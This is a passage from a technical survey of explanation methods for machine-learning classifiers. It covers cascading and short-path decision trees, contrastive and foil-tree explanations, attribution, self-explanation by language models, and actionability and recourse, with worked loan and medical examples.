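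Correlations between features also affect precision. In the example with x₁, if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are each true half the time but always equal to one another, the precision of x₁ alone is 1/2 instead of 7/8.

*On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) contrasts methods based on δ-relevant sets with a related method called probabilistic sufficient explanation. Methods based on δ-relevant sets can offer provable precision, but they assume that all inputs are equally likely, which gives weight to applicants who may not exist. Probabilistic sufficient explanation measures precision on a distribution taken from data, which can be wrong or out of date, and its heuristic search may miss the best explanation.

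An ordinary supportive reason avoids this choice because it holds for every input, however rare. Izza and colleagues use this to argue against less rigorous methods. They object that an explanation that fits both approved and refused loans gives no insight into why one was refused. A δ-relevant set with a precision below 1 also fits both. Its advantage is that the bank can calculate how often the set fails and tell the applicant, provided the bank also says which applicants it counted.

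## Models built to give short reasons

Removing redundant tests shortens a trained tree's explanations without changing its predictions. The alternative is to train a different model whose predictions have short explanations from the start.

To give short reasons, Zhang and colleagues use Cascading Decision Trees, which replace one large tree with a series of small ones. Their main idea is to separate the decision path from the explanation path, which is what the user sees.

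### Building a cascade

The method handles two classes and gives short explanations for only one of them, which Zhang and colleagues call positive. In a medical dataset, this would usually mean having the disease. Training works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary decision tree to the training data, but limit its depth. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of three tests.
2. Mark a leaf as positive if at least 80% of the training cases that reach it are positive.
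3. Remove the positive cases that reached those leaves from the training data, and keep all the others.
4. Fit another shallow tree to what remains, and repeat until a tree has no positive leaves.

To classify a new case, the model runs it through these subtrees in order. If the case reaches a positive leaf, the model stops, predicts positive and shows only the path through that subtree. If the case doesn't reach a positive leaf in any subtree, the model predicts negative.

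Zhang and colleagues give an example with ten training cases, each with four true-or-false features. In a new case, Sample11, only feature 4 is true. A standard tree tests features 1, 2 and 3, which are all false, and predicts positive, so its explanation has three tests. In the cascade, the first subtree does not classify Sample11 as positive. The second tests feature 4, which is true, and predicts positive, so the explanation has one test.

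The standard tree's path does not include feature 4, so trimming that path could not have produced this reason. The shorter reason explains a different classifier's prediction, since the two models' predictions also differ in some other cases. For example, if features 3 and 4 are true and the other two are false, the cascade predicts positive and the standard tree predicts negative.

### Why the explanation can skip the earlier subtrees

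Sample11 went through the first subtree, but its explanation leaves that subtree out. The explanation is still sufficient because the prediction stays positive as long as feature 4 is true, whatever the values of the other three features. With feature 4 true, the first subtree either predicts positive or passes the case to the second subtree, which predicts positive because feature 4 is true.

The argument works for any number of earlier subtrees, because none of them can return a negative. An explanation path therefore always meets the definition of a sufficient set of features, but it may not be a smallest one. Here is a hand-built cascade that makes the same decisions as the loan tree, with refusal as the positive class:

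1. Does the applicant earn at least $30,000? If not, refuse. If so, have they held the same job for at least a year? If not, refuse. If so, pass them on.
2. Does the applicant owe more than $20,000? If not, pass them on. If so, do they have a guarantor? If not, refuse. If so, pass them on.
3. Does the applicant owe more than $20,000? If so, approve. If not, have they missed a payment in the past year? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

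The second subtree classifies Dana, and her explanation path consists of her debt and her lack of a guarantor, which is exactly her supportive reason. But a cascade's explanation paths can still need trimming. For example, the first subtree classifies an applicant who earns enough but started a new job last month, and that applicant's path includes income, which made no difference.

### What negative predictions lose

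An approved applicant has been through every subtree, and no single subtree accounts for the approval. If Dana had a guarantor, a supportive reason for approving her would need four features: her income, time in the job, debt and guarantor. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns no explanation path for a negative prediction.

They note that a user could target the negative class instead. A bank that has to justify refusals could make refusal the positive class, as in the example above. But a hospital that wants to explain both why one patient has a disease and why another does not would get short reasons for only one of them.

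Sometimes this costs nothing, because no short supportive reason exists, as when the fraud filter clears a payment.

### Training on what is left over

Each later subtree trains on fewer positive cases than the one before, but on just as many negative ones. Putting the removed positives back could only raise the share of positives among the cases that fit a leaf's conditions, so removing them does not make the subtree's positive leaves look more reliable than they are.

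The filtering makes positive leaves harder to find. Suppose 90 of the 100 training cases with a certain symptom have the disease, and an earlier subtree has already caught 70 of the 90. The remaining 20 share a leaf with the 10 healthy cases, so only 67% of the cases in that leaf are positive. This is below the 80% threshold, so the later subtree does not catch them. If no other subtree does, the model classifies all 30 cases as healthy, although 20 have the disease.

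Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets against a standard tree and a single tree limited to a depth of three. The explanation lengths are averages over positive predictions.

| Dataset | Tests: standard | Tests: depth three | Tests: cascade | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: depth three | Accuracy: cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.66 | 2.31 | 1.99 | 93.2% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
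| Ionosphere | 2.69 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 85.9% | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| Sonar | 3.81 | 2.66 | 1.94 | 74.3% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Mean | 3.06 | 2.15 | 1.78 | 84.5% | 80.4% | 82.8% |

Most of the shortening comes from the depth limit. A single shallow tree cuts the mean explanation length from 3.06 tests to 2.15, about 70% of the total reduction. On the first two datasets, the cascade shortens explanations a little further and raises accuracy by more than the depth limit lowered it. On sonar, it recovers almost none of the lost accuracy.

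The sonar task is to tell rocks from mines, with rocks as the positive class. In an average test round, the cascade missed 10 of about 22 rocks, while the standard tree missed about five. The cascade also made fewer positive predictions per round, about 16 compared with about 23 for the standard tree, which makes the comparison of explanation lengths less fair. If the missed rocks would have needed long explanations, the cascade's average is low partly because it excludes them.

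In a separate experiment, the models predicted whether a software change would make its automatic build fail. The cascade shortened the mean explanation from 2.31 tests to 2.18, with almost identical accuracy (90.55% against 90.50%). The standard tree's explanations were already short, so there was little room to shorten them.

In the abstract of a revised version from 2022, Zhang and colleagues report explanation paths that are 63.38% shorter on average, compared with 40.8% in the 2020 version. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, because the earlier figure was for positive classifications only and the new abstract drops that qualification. In 2020 the aim was to shorten explanations while keeping accuracy about the same. In the revision, Zhang and colleagues also claim that the method improves test accuracy, because long paths can fit quirks of the training data, and that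 it gives better results when some of a case's values are missing.

The sufficiency argument suggests one way a cascade could handle missing values. If the bank did not know how long Dana had been in her job, it could not finish the first subtree. But it could still run the second, which would lead to a refusal whatever the result of the first.

### Counting features instead of tests

Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, keep a single tree and change how it grows. They measure a path's length by the number of distinct features on it, so testing the same feature again does not add to the length.

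They compare their method with CART, a widely used program for growing trees, on a dataset called Sensorless. Each program produced a tree of the same size, and in each tree they picked out a leaf that covered about 11,500 training cases of the same class. The rule for CART's leaf uses three features:

- D11 is between −0.11 and 0.07
- D9 is above −0.01
- D10 is at most 0.03

The rule for the other leaf uses one: D11 is between −0.01 and 0.03.

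A tree with few features per path may have to test the same features repeatedly, but Souza and colleagues prove that this need not make its paths very long. Let n be the number of training examples and d the smallest maximum depth of any tree that classifies them all correctly. Some tree has the smallest possible maximum explanation size and a depth of at most 2d + log₂ n. With 1,024 examples and d = 8, this tree would need at most 26 tests on any path.

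The proof starts with a tree whose tests split a feature into all its values at once, so no path needs the same feature twice. It then replaces each test with a series of yes-or-no tests on the same feature, which adds depth but no new features. Each series separates the most common values first to keep the added depth small. Souza and colleagues also prove that a single tree cannot always be best on both measures. On some datasets, making the tree shallower than this bound by even a constant factor increases the explanation size by a factor of order log n.

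Finding the best tree is computationally hard, but a fast algorithm, SER-DT, comes within a factor of order log n of the best possible explanation size and depth, both on average and in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better order of approximation.

SER-DT counts the pairs of training examples that belong to different classes but are still together at a node. It multiplies this count by the total weight of the examples there and looks for a test that leaves each branch with at most half of the product. If there is none, it uses two tests on a single feature to isolate the value where most of the confusion remains.

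When several tests qualify, SER-DT chooses the one with the lowest Gini impurity, the chance that two examples drawn at random from the same branch belong to different classes. Before comparing tests, it multiplies a test's impurity by 0.97 if the path has already used the test's feature. Suppose a test on a new feature would leave an impurity of 0.300, and a test on a feature already in use would leave 0.305. The discount lowers 0.305 to about 0.296, so SER-DT reuses the old feature. The user can set a stronger discount, which gives shorter explanations and lower accuracy.

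Souza and colleagues compared SER-DT with CART on 20 datasets, averaging over ten random splits of each. These are their overall results and four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features per explanation: CART | Features per explanation: SER-DT | Accuracy: CART | Accuracy: SER-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 4.29 | 1.45 | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Sensorless | 4.03 | 2.94 | 80.1% | 87.4% |
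| Poker hand | 4.30 | 1.80 | 55.0% | 52.9% |
| Letter recognition | 5.50 | 3.34 | 47.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean of all 20 | 3.97 | 2.93 | 82.2% | 82.3% |

SER-DT's average explanation was never longer than CART's, and on nine datasets it was at least 25% shorter. Accuracy differed by more than one percentage point on seven datasets, with SER-DT ahead on three and behind on four. SER-DT's largest advantage in accuracy was on Sensorless, the dataset that the example leaf came from.

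This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the cascade because it covers more datasets and every class. It comes more from the measurements than from the theorem, whose guarantee applies only to trees that classify every training example correctly. The trees in the experiment stopped at a depth of six, which was often too shallow for that.

### Newer trees with short paths

In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) shorten paths by letting each test have more than two outcomes. One test could sort incomes into three ranges, which would take two tests in a standard tree. With four tests on each path, a tree can have up to 81 leaves if each test has three outcomes, compared with 16 if each test is yes-or-no.

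On 21 datasets, the method had the best mean accuracy, adjusted for unequal class sizes, among single trees with the same depth limit. However, its trees had more leaves than the others. The higher accuracy is worth the extra leaves for an applicant, who sees only one path, but not for an auditor who has to read the whole tree.

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer in form to the cascade. Each small tree either makes a prediction or passes the case on, and the last tree can pass it to a complex model that people cannot follow. Unlike a subtree in a cascade, each tree can predict either class, so both approvals and refusals can come early.

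With that flexibility, the argument for leaving the earlier trees out of the explanation no longer holds. Suppose the first tree approves everyone with a guarantor, and the second refuses everyone who owes more than $20,000. "You owe more than $20,000" is not sufficient for a refusal, because the first tree would approve someone with that debt and a guarantor. Heile and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to an ordered list of rules, with one rule for each leaf that makes a prediction. A rule in such a list applies only if no earlier rule did, so a complete explanation has to cover the earlier rules too.

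Later trees trained only on the leftover cases can fit them too closely, so Heile and colleagues also train them on the cases that earlier trees have settled. Each settled case gets less weight the further it is from the undecided cases. The same change might help Zhang and colleagues' later subtrees, which are trained without the positives that earlier subtrees caught.

When these trees could pass up to about 40% of cases to the complex model, they came within two percentage points of the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on all 25 datasets. With a limit of 50%, they averaged at most 7.5 tests per case on every dataset, and at most 5.5 on most. The trees give no short reason for the cases they pass on.

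### Training for short contrastive reasons

These methods all shorten decision paths, which helps with supportive reasons. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead train models to have short contrastive reasons. They argue that people who are refused a loan care about the length of their own explanation, not the size of the model, and that a large model can still give short explanations.

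The Sparse Explanation Value is the number of a refused applicant's features that would have to change to reference values, such as the typical values of approved applicants, to turn the refusal into an approval. Someone refused only for having no credit history has a value of 1, however many features the model uses. Because features can change only to their reference values, the Sparse Explanation Value can be higher than the number of features in the shortest contrastive reason, but never lower.

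An explanation with a low value, meaning few changes, is not always sensible. In a follow-up, *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) give the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who learns that 15 years would have been enough. Only one feature changes, but the applicant would need to have had credit since the age of six. To avoid such explanations, they use several references and compare each applicant with a nearby reference.

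Training also includes a penalty. For each refused applicant, the program replaces one feature at a time with its reference value and records the lowest resulting probability of refusal. If this is below 0.5, one change is enough to reverse the refusal, and the penalty stays at its minimum. Otherwise, the penalty rises with the probability.

One method for decision trees searches all the small trees that are about as accurate as the best one and chooses the tree with the lowest average number of changes needed to reverse an unfavourable prediction. The search reached an average of 1.00 without reducing accuracy, so everyone with the unfavourable prediction was one change away from the other outcome.

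Most trees get close to 1.00 anyway, so this is less impressive than it sounds. If a refusal leaf and an approval leaf share the same final test, changing the answer to that test is enough to reverse the refusal. Dana's refusal, for example, could be reversed by changing the answer to the guarantor test. Luis is an exception because he needs three changes. A tree could give him a one-change reason only by applying different criteria, which would change the decisions for some applicants.

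Luis's case also shows that the two kinds of training can conflict. Putting the income test first gives him the shortest possible path but does not shorten his contrastive reason.

### Train for brevity or trim afterwards?

Trimming takes little computation and cannot reduce accuracy, because it does not change the model. But it can only find short reasons that already exist for the classifier's predictions. If a prediction really depends on five features, every sufficient reason for it includes all five, and a shorter reason would require a different model.

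SER-DT builds a single tree, so it cannot avoid the fraud filter's 20-test path. A cascade of 20 subtrees, each testing one sign, can give a shorter explanation. A payment with only the last sign still goes through 20 tests, but its explanation path contains only one. Trimming the long path of an ordinary tree gives the same one-sign reason without training a new model.

The published gains probably overstate the advantage of training models to give short explanations. Both Zhang et al. and Souza et al. measured the standard tree's explanations by their full paths, which include redundant tests. Trimming CART's paths might have achieved some of the drop from 3.97 features to 2.93, for example. A fairer test would trim both models' explanations and compare their length and accuracy.

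A related problem offers some evidence that planning ahead may add little. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) studies trees that pass difficult cases to a complex model. It compares two methods that plan for this while building the tree with one that takes a finished CART tree and chooses which leaves should pass cases on. Over 15 datasets, the three methods' error rates were within 0.60 percentage points of one another on average. Gaps were larger on several small datasets, up to 10.9 points, but did not consistently favour any method.

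Planning did help on an artificial dataset where the complex model was much more accurate for some kinds of case than others. The comparison is only suggestive, because it concerns which cases to explain rather than how briefly to explain them. Still, it makes trimming a sensible first step for a bank that already has an accurate tree. If the trimmed reasons are still too long, retraining is worth trying, provided the bank checks which applicants would get a different decision.

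## Contrastive reasons for classifiers that are not trees

Random forests and neural networks have no single decision path to read. A neural network computes a score for each class through layers of weighted sums. Its predictions still have exact supportive and contrastive reasons, but computing them is usually too slow for large networks, so most methods for these models approximate the reasons.

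### Local foil trees

One approach is to explain a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018), van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues use a small decision tree as the surrogate. They wanted to shorten explanations that score every feature, because a full list of scores is long and any cutoff is arbitrary. Their method works as follows:

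1. Take the class the model predicted and choose a foil, by default the second most likely class.
2. Sample or generate cases near the input, and label each one by whether the model predicts the foil for it.
3. Train a decision tree on these labels, giving more weight to cases closer to the input.
4. Find the leaf that the input reaches and the nearest leaf labelled with the foil, counting the tests between them.
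5. Drop the conditions that both paths share, merge any that concern the same feature, and report what remains.

Suppose a random forest sorts irises into three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. It predicts virginica for a flower whose petals are 2 cm wide and 4.8 cm long, and a botanist asks why it did not predict versicolor. The forest's predictions for similar flowers might produce this invented tree:

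1. Are the petals wider than 0.8 cm? If not, "not versicolor". If so, go to test 2.
2. Are the petals wider than 1.7 cm? If so, "not versicolor". If not, go to test 3.
3. Are the petals longer than 5 cm? If so, "not versicolor". If not, "versicolor".

The flower's path ends at test 2, and the only versicolor leaf comes after test 3. Both paths have the same result at test 1, so the explanation omits that condition. The explanation is that a versicolor would have petals at most 1.7 cm wide and at most 5 cm long.

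This flower's petals are already shorter than 5 cm, so only their width has to change. The published steps include the extra condition because they compare the two paths with each other instead of comparing the foil's path with the flower's measurements. The second comparison would leave only the condition on width, which is the tree's contrastive reason.

Van der Waa and colleagues tried the method on four types of model and three datasets with 4, 9 and 13 features. The explanations had 1.33 tests on average. This average slightly understates their length because it counts cases where the method found no difference to report as explanations with zero tests. For three of the models on the diabetes data, such cases lowered the average to 0.98.

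The explanations were not tested on people. One in the paper's sample dialogue is short and contrastive but wrong, and a reader could easily miss the mistake. The user is told that a setosa would need narrower petals (at most 0.8 cm) and wider sepals (more than 3.3 cm) to be a versicolor. In the dataset, every setosa has petals narrower than 0.8 cm and every versicolor has petals wider than that, so the dialogue seems to give setosa's conditions to versicolor.

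### What is present and what is missing

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the Contrastive Explanations Method, which searches for small changes to the input instead of fitting a surrogate. A pertinent positive is a small part of the input that gets the same prediction when everything else is left blank. A pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the prediction, so its absence helps to explain the result. In one of the paper's examples, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would make the network classify it as a 5.

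To find a pertinent negative for an input x₀ with predicted class t₀, the method looks for the addition δ that minimises:

c·f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term pushes the prediction away from t₀. Its loss f is the score of t₀ on the changed input minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical inputs. It reproduces unusual ones badly, so this term discourages unrealistic changes. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

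For a pertinent positive, δ is instead the part of the input to keep. The method runs only that part through the classifier and reverses the first term of the loss, which then falls until t₀ has the highest score by the chosen margin.

We can compare these with logical reasons by returning to Omar, who has a runny nose but no itchy eyes. The program predicts a cold, but would predict hay fever if he also had itchy eyes. His pertinent positive is the runny nose, because a patient with only that symptom gets the same prediction. It is not a supportive reason, because it does not guarantee that prediction for a patient who also has itchy eyes.

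Omar's pertinent negative is itchy eyes. Combining it with his pertinent positive, a runny nose, gives his supportive reason, "a runny nose and no itchy eyes". Combining the two does not always give a supportive reason. If a fraud filter clears a payment with none of its 20 warning signs, the pertinent positive is empty, because the filter would clear a blank payment too. Any one sign is a pertinent negative, but the supportive reason has to list all 20 absences.

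Pertinent negatives are closer to contrastive reasons, since both identify changes that would alter the prediction. However, a pertinent negative can only add something, so the search for one cannot find that losing his runny nose would change Omar's prediction to "well". The penalties also favour small changes but do not guarantee that no smaller one exists.

The method also needs a sensible meaning for "blank". A black pixel is a natural choice for handwritten digits. If blank meant zero on a loan form, the loan tree would refuse an empty form for having no income, so Dana's pertinent positive would contain no features.

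Dhurandhar and colleagues checked their explanations by running them through the classifiers. On digits, invoices and brain scans, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. This is good evidence that the explanations are true of the classifiers, though not that they are the shortest available.

Experts also judged explanations of a network that rated invoices as low, medium or high risk. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% of the explanations from an existing method that scores features. With 45 invoices, the difference is about one invoice, and acceptance measures only plausibility. The rating of one medium-risk invoice could have changed to either low or high. The contrastive method explained why the invoice was not high risk, because that took the smaller change, but a supplier would probably want to know why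 it was not low risk.

### What separates one class from another

Attribution methods give each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. The score usually concerns a single class, which can be misleading. Suppose a simple classifier adds up points for each of two kinds of seabird, and a photograph shows a bird with a hooked bill and dark plumage.

| Feature | Points for albatross | Points for fulmar | Difference |
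|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Dark plumage | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The classifier predicts an albatross. The bill contributes most to the albatross's total, but it contributes even more to the fulmar's. So only the plumage explains why the prediction is an albatross rather than a fulmar.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, state the problem precisely for classifiers of this kind. If we give every class ten more points for a hooked bill, all the totals rise equally and no prediction changes, but the bill's score for albatross rises from 5 to 15. The difference column stays the same, so it better describes how the classifier chooses.

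With more than two classes, Wang and Wang take a feature's score for the class being explained and subtract a weighted average of its scores for the other classes, giving more weight to classes to which the model assigns higher probabilities. They prove that, for gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the class's probability instead of its raw score.

One test used photographs of 200 bird species and blurred everything except the areas marked as evidence for the model's second choice. If those areas distinguish the second choice from the first, its probability relative to the first should rise. It rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with GradCAM, a common way of marking these areas, and to 0.78 with the contrastive version.

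Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, show that ordinary saliency maps can fail to distinguish between two likely classes. For a photograph of a screwdriver, a network gave "screwdriver" a probability of 0.49 and "syringe" 0.38, and the maps for the two classes were almost identical. When the team contrasted the two classes, they found that the handle supported "screwdriver" and the shaft supported "syringe".

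Xie and colleagues also found a problem with using the second most likely class as the foil, as local foil trees do by default. In a photograph of several instruments, the two most likely labels were "cello" (0.839) and "acoustic guitar" (0.081), but they referred to different objects. The main alternative label for the cello was "violin" (0.021). They therefore group classes that often appear together among a model's top predictions. They first contrast the groups, which shows where each object is, and then contrast the classes within each group.

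These maps explain a contrast, but they are not contrastive reasons in the logical sense. They do not specify a change that would produce the other class, and they score every part of the image, so someone must choose a cutoff to get a short explanation.

### When a short reason is false of the classifier

An explanation from a foil tree may be false of the model that the tree imitates. *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (Robeer, 2018) documents software for the method with an example from a random forest. The forest predicted setosa rather than versicolor, and the explanation was that the flower's sepals were at most 6.517 cm long and its petals at most 0.868 cm wide. Robeer adds that the forest would have predicted versicolor if both measurements had been above these limits, but the method establishes this only for the foil tree. The sepal condition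 is also a poor guide to the species, because most versicolor flowers in the dataset have sepals no longer than 6.5 cm.

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the original model. Van der Waa and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the proportion of the surrogate's foil predictions that the model also makes with the proportion of the model's foil predictions that the surrogate reproduces. The average score was 0.93 and the lowest was 0.86.

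The choice of measure matters when checking how closely a foil tree matches the classifier it explains. Suppose the bank replaces its loan tree with a neural network and compares a foil tree with the network on 1,000 applicants. The foil tree approves 60 applicants, the network approves 35 of those 60, and both refuse the other 940. They agree on 97.5% of applicants, but the network would refuse 42% of the people the foil tree approves. This matters because the explanations tell refused applicants how to join the group the foil tree approves. The F1 score of 0.74 reflects the problem better than the agreement rate does.

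Each explanation depends on one leaf, so it can be wrong even when the F1 score, which is an average, is high. The nearest foil leaf gives the shortest explanation, but it may have a high error rate or cover very few cases. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest favouring more accurate leaves, which could make explanations longer but more often correct.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) estimates the fidelity of each explanation separately. The program turns the paths of a tree into linear inequalities, so users can describe the explanation they want instead of programming a search for it. For example, a user can ask for a contrastive rule that keeps race and sex the same and does not lower age. A query can also cover a range of people, such as everyone over 40, or two models at once.

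If the tree is the classifier itself, the program's contrastive rules are exact. If the tree is a surrogate for another model, the program draws 10,000 random points from the region a rule describes and counts how often the original model gives the expected class. In one example with income data, a surrogate agreed with the original model on 92.1% of held-out cases, but one of its contrastive rules held for 99.8% of the sampled points. The estimate does not account for how common each combination of values is, and the program can make it only if the rule fixes every categorical feature and limits the range of every numerical one.

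### How sampling changes the answer

A surrogate can have high local fidelity and still give no contrastive explanation. On a German credit dataset, State and colleagues trained local surrogates with an average fidelity of 95.2%, but obtained contrastive rules for only 65% of the test cases. They attribute this to samples that were too close to the input to include the other prediction. If a model rejects every sampled applicant, a surrogate that always rejects will match it perfectly but have no foil leaf.

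A single surrogate for the whole dataset had a fidelity of only 76.7%, but gave rules for 77% of cases. The smallest changes it proposed were also more than five times as large on average, although the two averages cover different sets of cases.

The local samples also kept every categorical feature fixed. If the bank sampled this way, every applicant in Dana's sample would lack a guarantor. A surrogate could be used to find that a lower debt would get her the loan, but not that a guarantor would.

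### Which claims can still be checked

Without a readable model, supportive reasons are harder to verify than counterfactual explanations. A bank can check "If you owed $15,000, we would have approved the loan" by changing the debt on the applicant's form and running the model once. But "Your debt and lack of a guarantor are enough for a refusal, whatever else is on your form" has to hold for every possible form with those two facts. Testing a sample of those forms can find an exception, but it cannot prove that none exists.

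This is a strong argument for counterfactual explanations of complex models, and it does not depend on their being short. But a single run cannot show that a change is the smallest possible, because that would require ruling out every smaller change. It also cannot show that the applicant has no other options. Without a complete list of contrastive reasons, the bank cannot use duality to work out the supportive ones.

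### Explaining what language models write

Class-contrastive attribution extends easily to language models because they score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyses mistakes by tracing the score difference between a wrong token and a plausible alternative back to the prompt. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) does the same for speech translation, for example to find which parts of a recording led a model to choose the feminine "curiosa" over the masculine form.

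Explaining a whole response is harder because there is no fixed set of classes to choose a foil from. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) let the user define a score for how much a new response differs from the original, such as how strongly it contradicts the original. Their method masks parts of the prompt, uses another model to fill the gaps, and runs the edited prompts. It keeps editing the most promising prompts until a response scores high enough or it reaches its limit on runs.

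In one example, Llama-3.1-8B called political trends complex when the prompt mentioned "right-wing conservatism" but gave the opposite answer when it mentioned only "conservatism". Both responses in each contrast come from actual runs of the model. However, a separate model is used to classify whether they contradict each other, and the search is not guaranteed to find the fewest edits.

Asking a language model to explain its own predictions would take less work, but the short explanations it gives are often wrong. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models for changes that would alter the models' own predictions. On income data, the proposed changes worked 97% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, only 36% worked. Across all the datasets, the models found the true smallest change about 15% of the time, and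 more capable models were not clearly better.

*iFlip* (2026) describes a method that revises a counterfactual over several rounds, using feedback from the model such as its confidence and the words that most affected its prediction. Compared with three earlier methods, it achieved a better balance between changing the label and keeping edits small.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested a different kind of self-explanation. Small open models chose between candidates, such as films, and explained why they had rejected one of the others. A model might reply that a film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact to that profile and asked again. The control was an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

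When three models chose among four options, the missing fact moved choices towards the rejected candidate more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect was not significant with three other models, or when the original three had six options. This is weak evidence that the stated reasons affected the choices. But a stated reason may be true even if the model does not switch, because the candidate may have had other faults.

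A simpler check showed that in about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained that fact.

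## Actionability: when a reason tells someone what to change

A bank can change the age on a rejected applicant's form, run its model again and confirm that the model would have approved the same applicant at 20 years younger. The applicant's age is then a true, contrastive reason for the rejection, and it uses only one feature, but the applicant cannot act on it. An explanation is actionable if it identifies changes the affected person can make, though those changes may not be worth making.

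Before recommending a change, a bank or a doctor would need to know that it meets four conditions:

1. The feature can change. People can pay off debts, but they cannot get younger or change where they were born.
2. This person can change it. Many people could find a guarantor, but Dana may not know anyone willing to take the risk.
3. The change would alter the prediction. Dana could pay off $1,000, but she would still owe more than $20,000 and have no guarantor.
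4. The change would improve the real outcome. If Dana borrowed $6,000 from a cousin to pay down her debt and left the new loan off her form, the tree would approve her, but she would be no better able to repay.

A contrastive reason covers only the effect on the prediction, because a program can compute that effect from the classifier alone. Checking the other conditions requires facts about the person and the world.

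The purpose of a prediction affects how much the real outcome matters to the person. Dana wants the loan, so a changed prediction is enough for her to get it, although whether she can repay it will matter later. A patient benefits from a lower predicted risk of disease only if the actual risk also falls.

### A reason that names gender

Liu and Lorini give the example of Alice, who has a job and rents her home. A classifier approves loans for employed applicants who are male or own property, so it refuses her. Her gender alone is a contrastive reason, because the classifier would have approved a man with the same job and home. The only other single change that would get her approved is owning property, which someone who needs a loan may be unable to afford.

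The reason that names Alice's gender doesn't give her a way to qualify, but it is strong evidence of discrimination. If the lender's software hid every reason that applicants could not act on, she would see the advice to buy a home but not the reason that names her gender. Filtering explanations for actionability can therefore hide what an applicant most needs to know to challenge a decision.

### Two ways to lower a predicted risk

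In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) generate actionable explanations from a decision tree that predicts coronary heart disease. Their data cover 2,874 people and record who developed the disease within ten years.

One case is an overweight man aged 57.8 who neither smokes nor drinks and has high total cholesterol and borderline HDL ("good") cholesterol. The tree predicts that he is at high risk. His path has four conditions: being male, being between 43 and 60, having high total cholesterol and having borderline HDL cholesterol.

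If he asks what would change the prediction to low risk, the program gives two answers. Either his total cholesterol could fall from high to any other level, or his HDL cholesterol could rise from borderline to optimal. Each is enough if nothing else changes.

The program extracts these answers from the paths to "low risk", much as one extracts contrastive reasons from a tree. But it keeps the new values, combines changes to the same feature into one phrase, and skips any path that would require a different age or gender. Maruf and colleagues exclude those two features to keep the answers short and because people usually cannot change them, at least in the short term.

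The answer about HDL cholesterol depends on a test outside the man's path. If his HDL were at the optimal level, the tree would also test how much he smokes, and it would still predict high risk if he smoked more than 28 cigarettes a day. He does not smoke, so the HDL change is enough to change the prediction.

He will get older whatever he does. The age range on his path ends at 60.5, so he will leave that path in less than three years and the advice may no longer apply, which the explanation does not mention.

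The program gives a different answer if he asks why it did not predict low risk. It calculates the probability of low risk at each test on his path and picks the test with the largest drop. For men his age with borderline HDL cholesterol, the probability is about 60%, and it falls to zero for those who also have high total cholesterol, so the program names only his total cholesterol. This contrastive answer is shorter but leaves out one of his two options.

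### When the prediction improves but the person does not

This man would learn from the same program that his prediction would stay the same if he started smoking. That is true of the tree, because it has already put him in the higher of its two classes, but he could easily take it to mean that smoking would not harm his heart.

Another person in the study is 45, does not smoke and has optimal HDL cholesterol. The program's explanation is that the prediction of low risk would stay the same if the person's blood pressure or diabetes status changed. The tree does not use either feature, because neither improved its accuracy. A feature may add no accuracy because other features already contain the same information, so its absence from the tree does not mean it is safe to ignore.

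The recommended changes also need evidence from outside the tree. The tree learned from records of who became ill, not from an experiment in which people changed their cholesterol. People with high cholesterol may differ from others in ways that also affect their hearts. A doctor would need evidence from treatment trials before telling the man that lowering his cholesterol would protect him.

His high-risk prediction may also be a false alarm. About 90% of people in the test data were in the low-risk class, but the tree's overall accuracy was 82%. Maruf and colleagues trained it to allow for the class imbalance, which can mean more false alarms but fewer missed cases. Even if it caught every high-risk case, these figures imply that fewer than four in ten of its high-risk predictions were correct.

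### The cheapest change

Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic recourse" for a person's ability to get a better decision from a model by changing their own situation. They usually treat finding it as a search for the least costly change. Let x be the person's current form, x′ a changed form and d the class the person wants. Let A(x) be the set of forms that the person could reach from x. The problem is to find the x′ that minimises

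cost(x, x′), subject to κ(x′) = d and x′ ∈ A(x)

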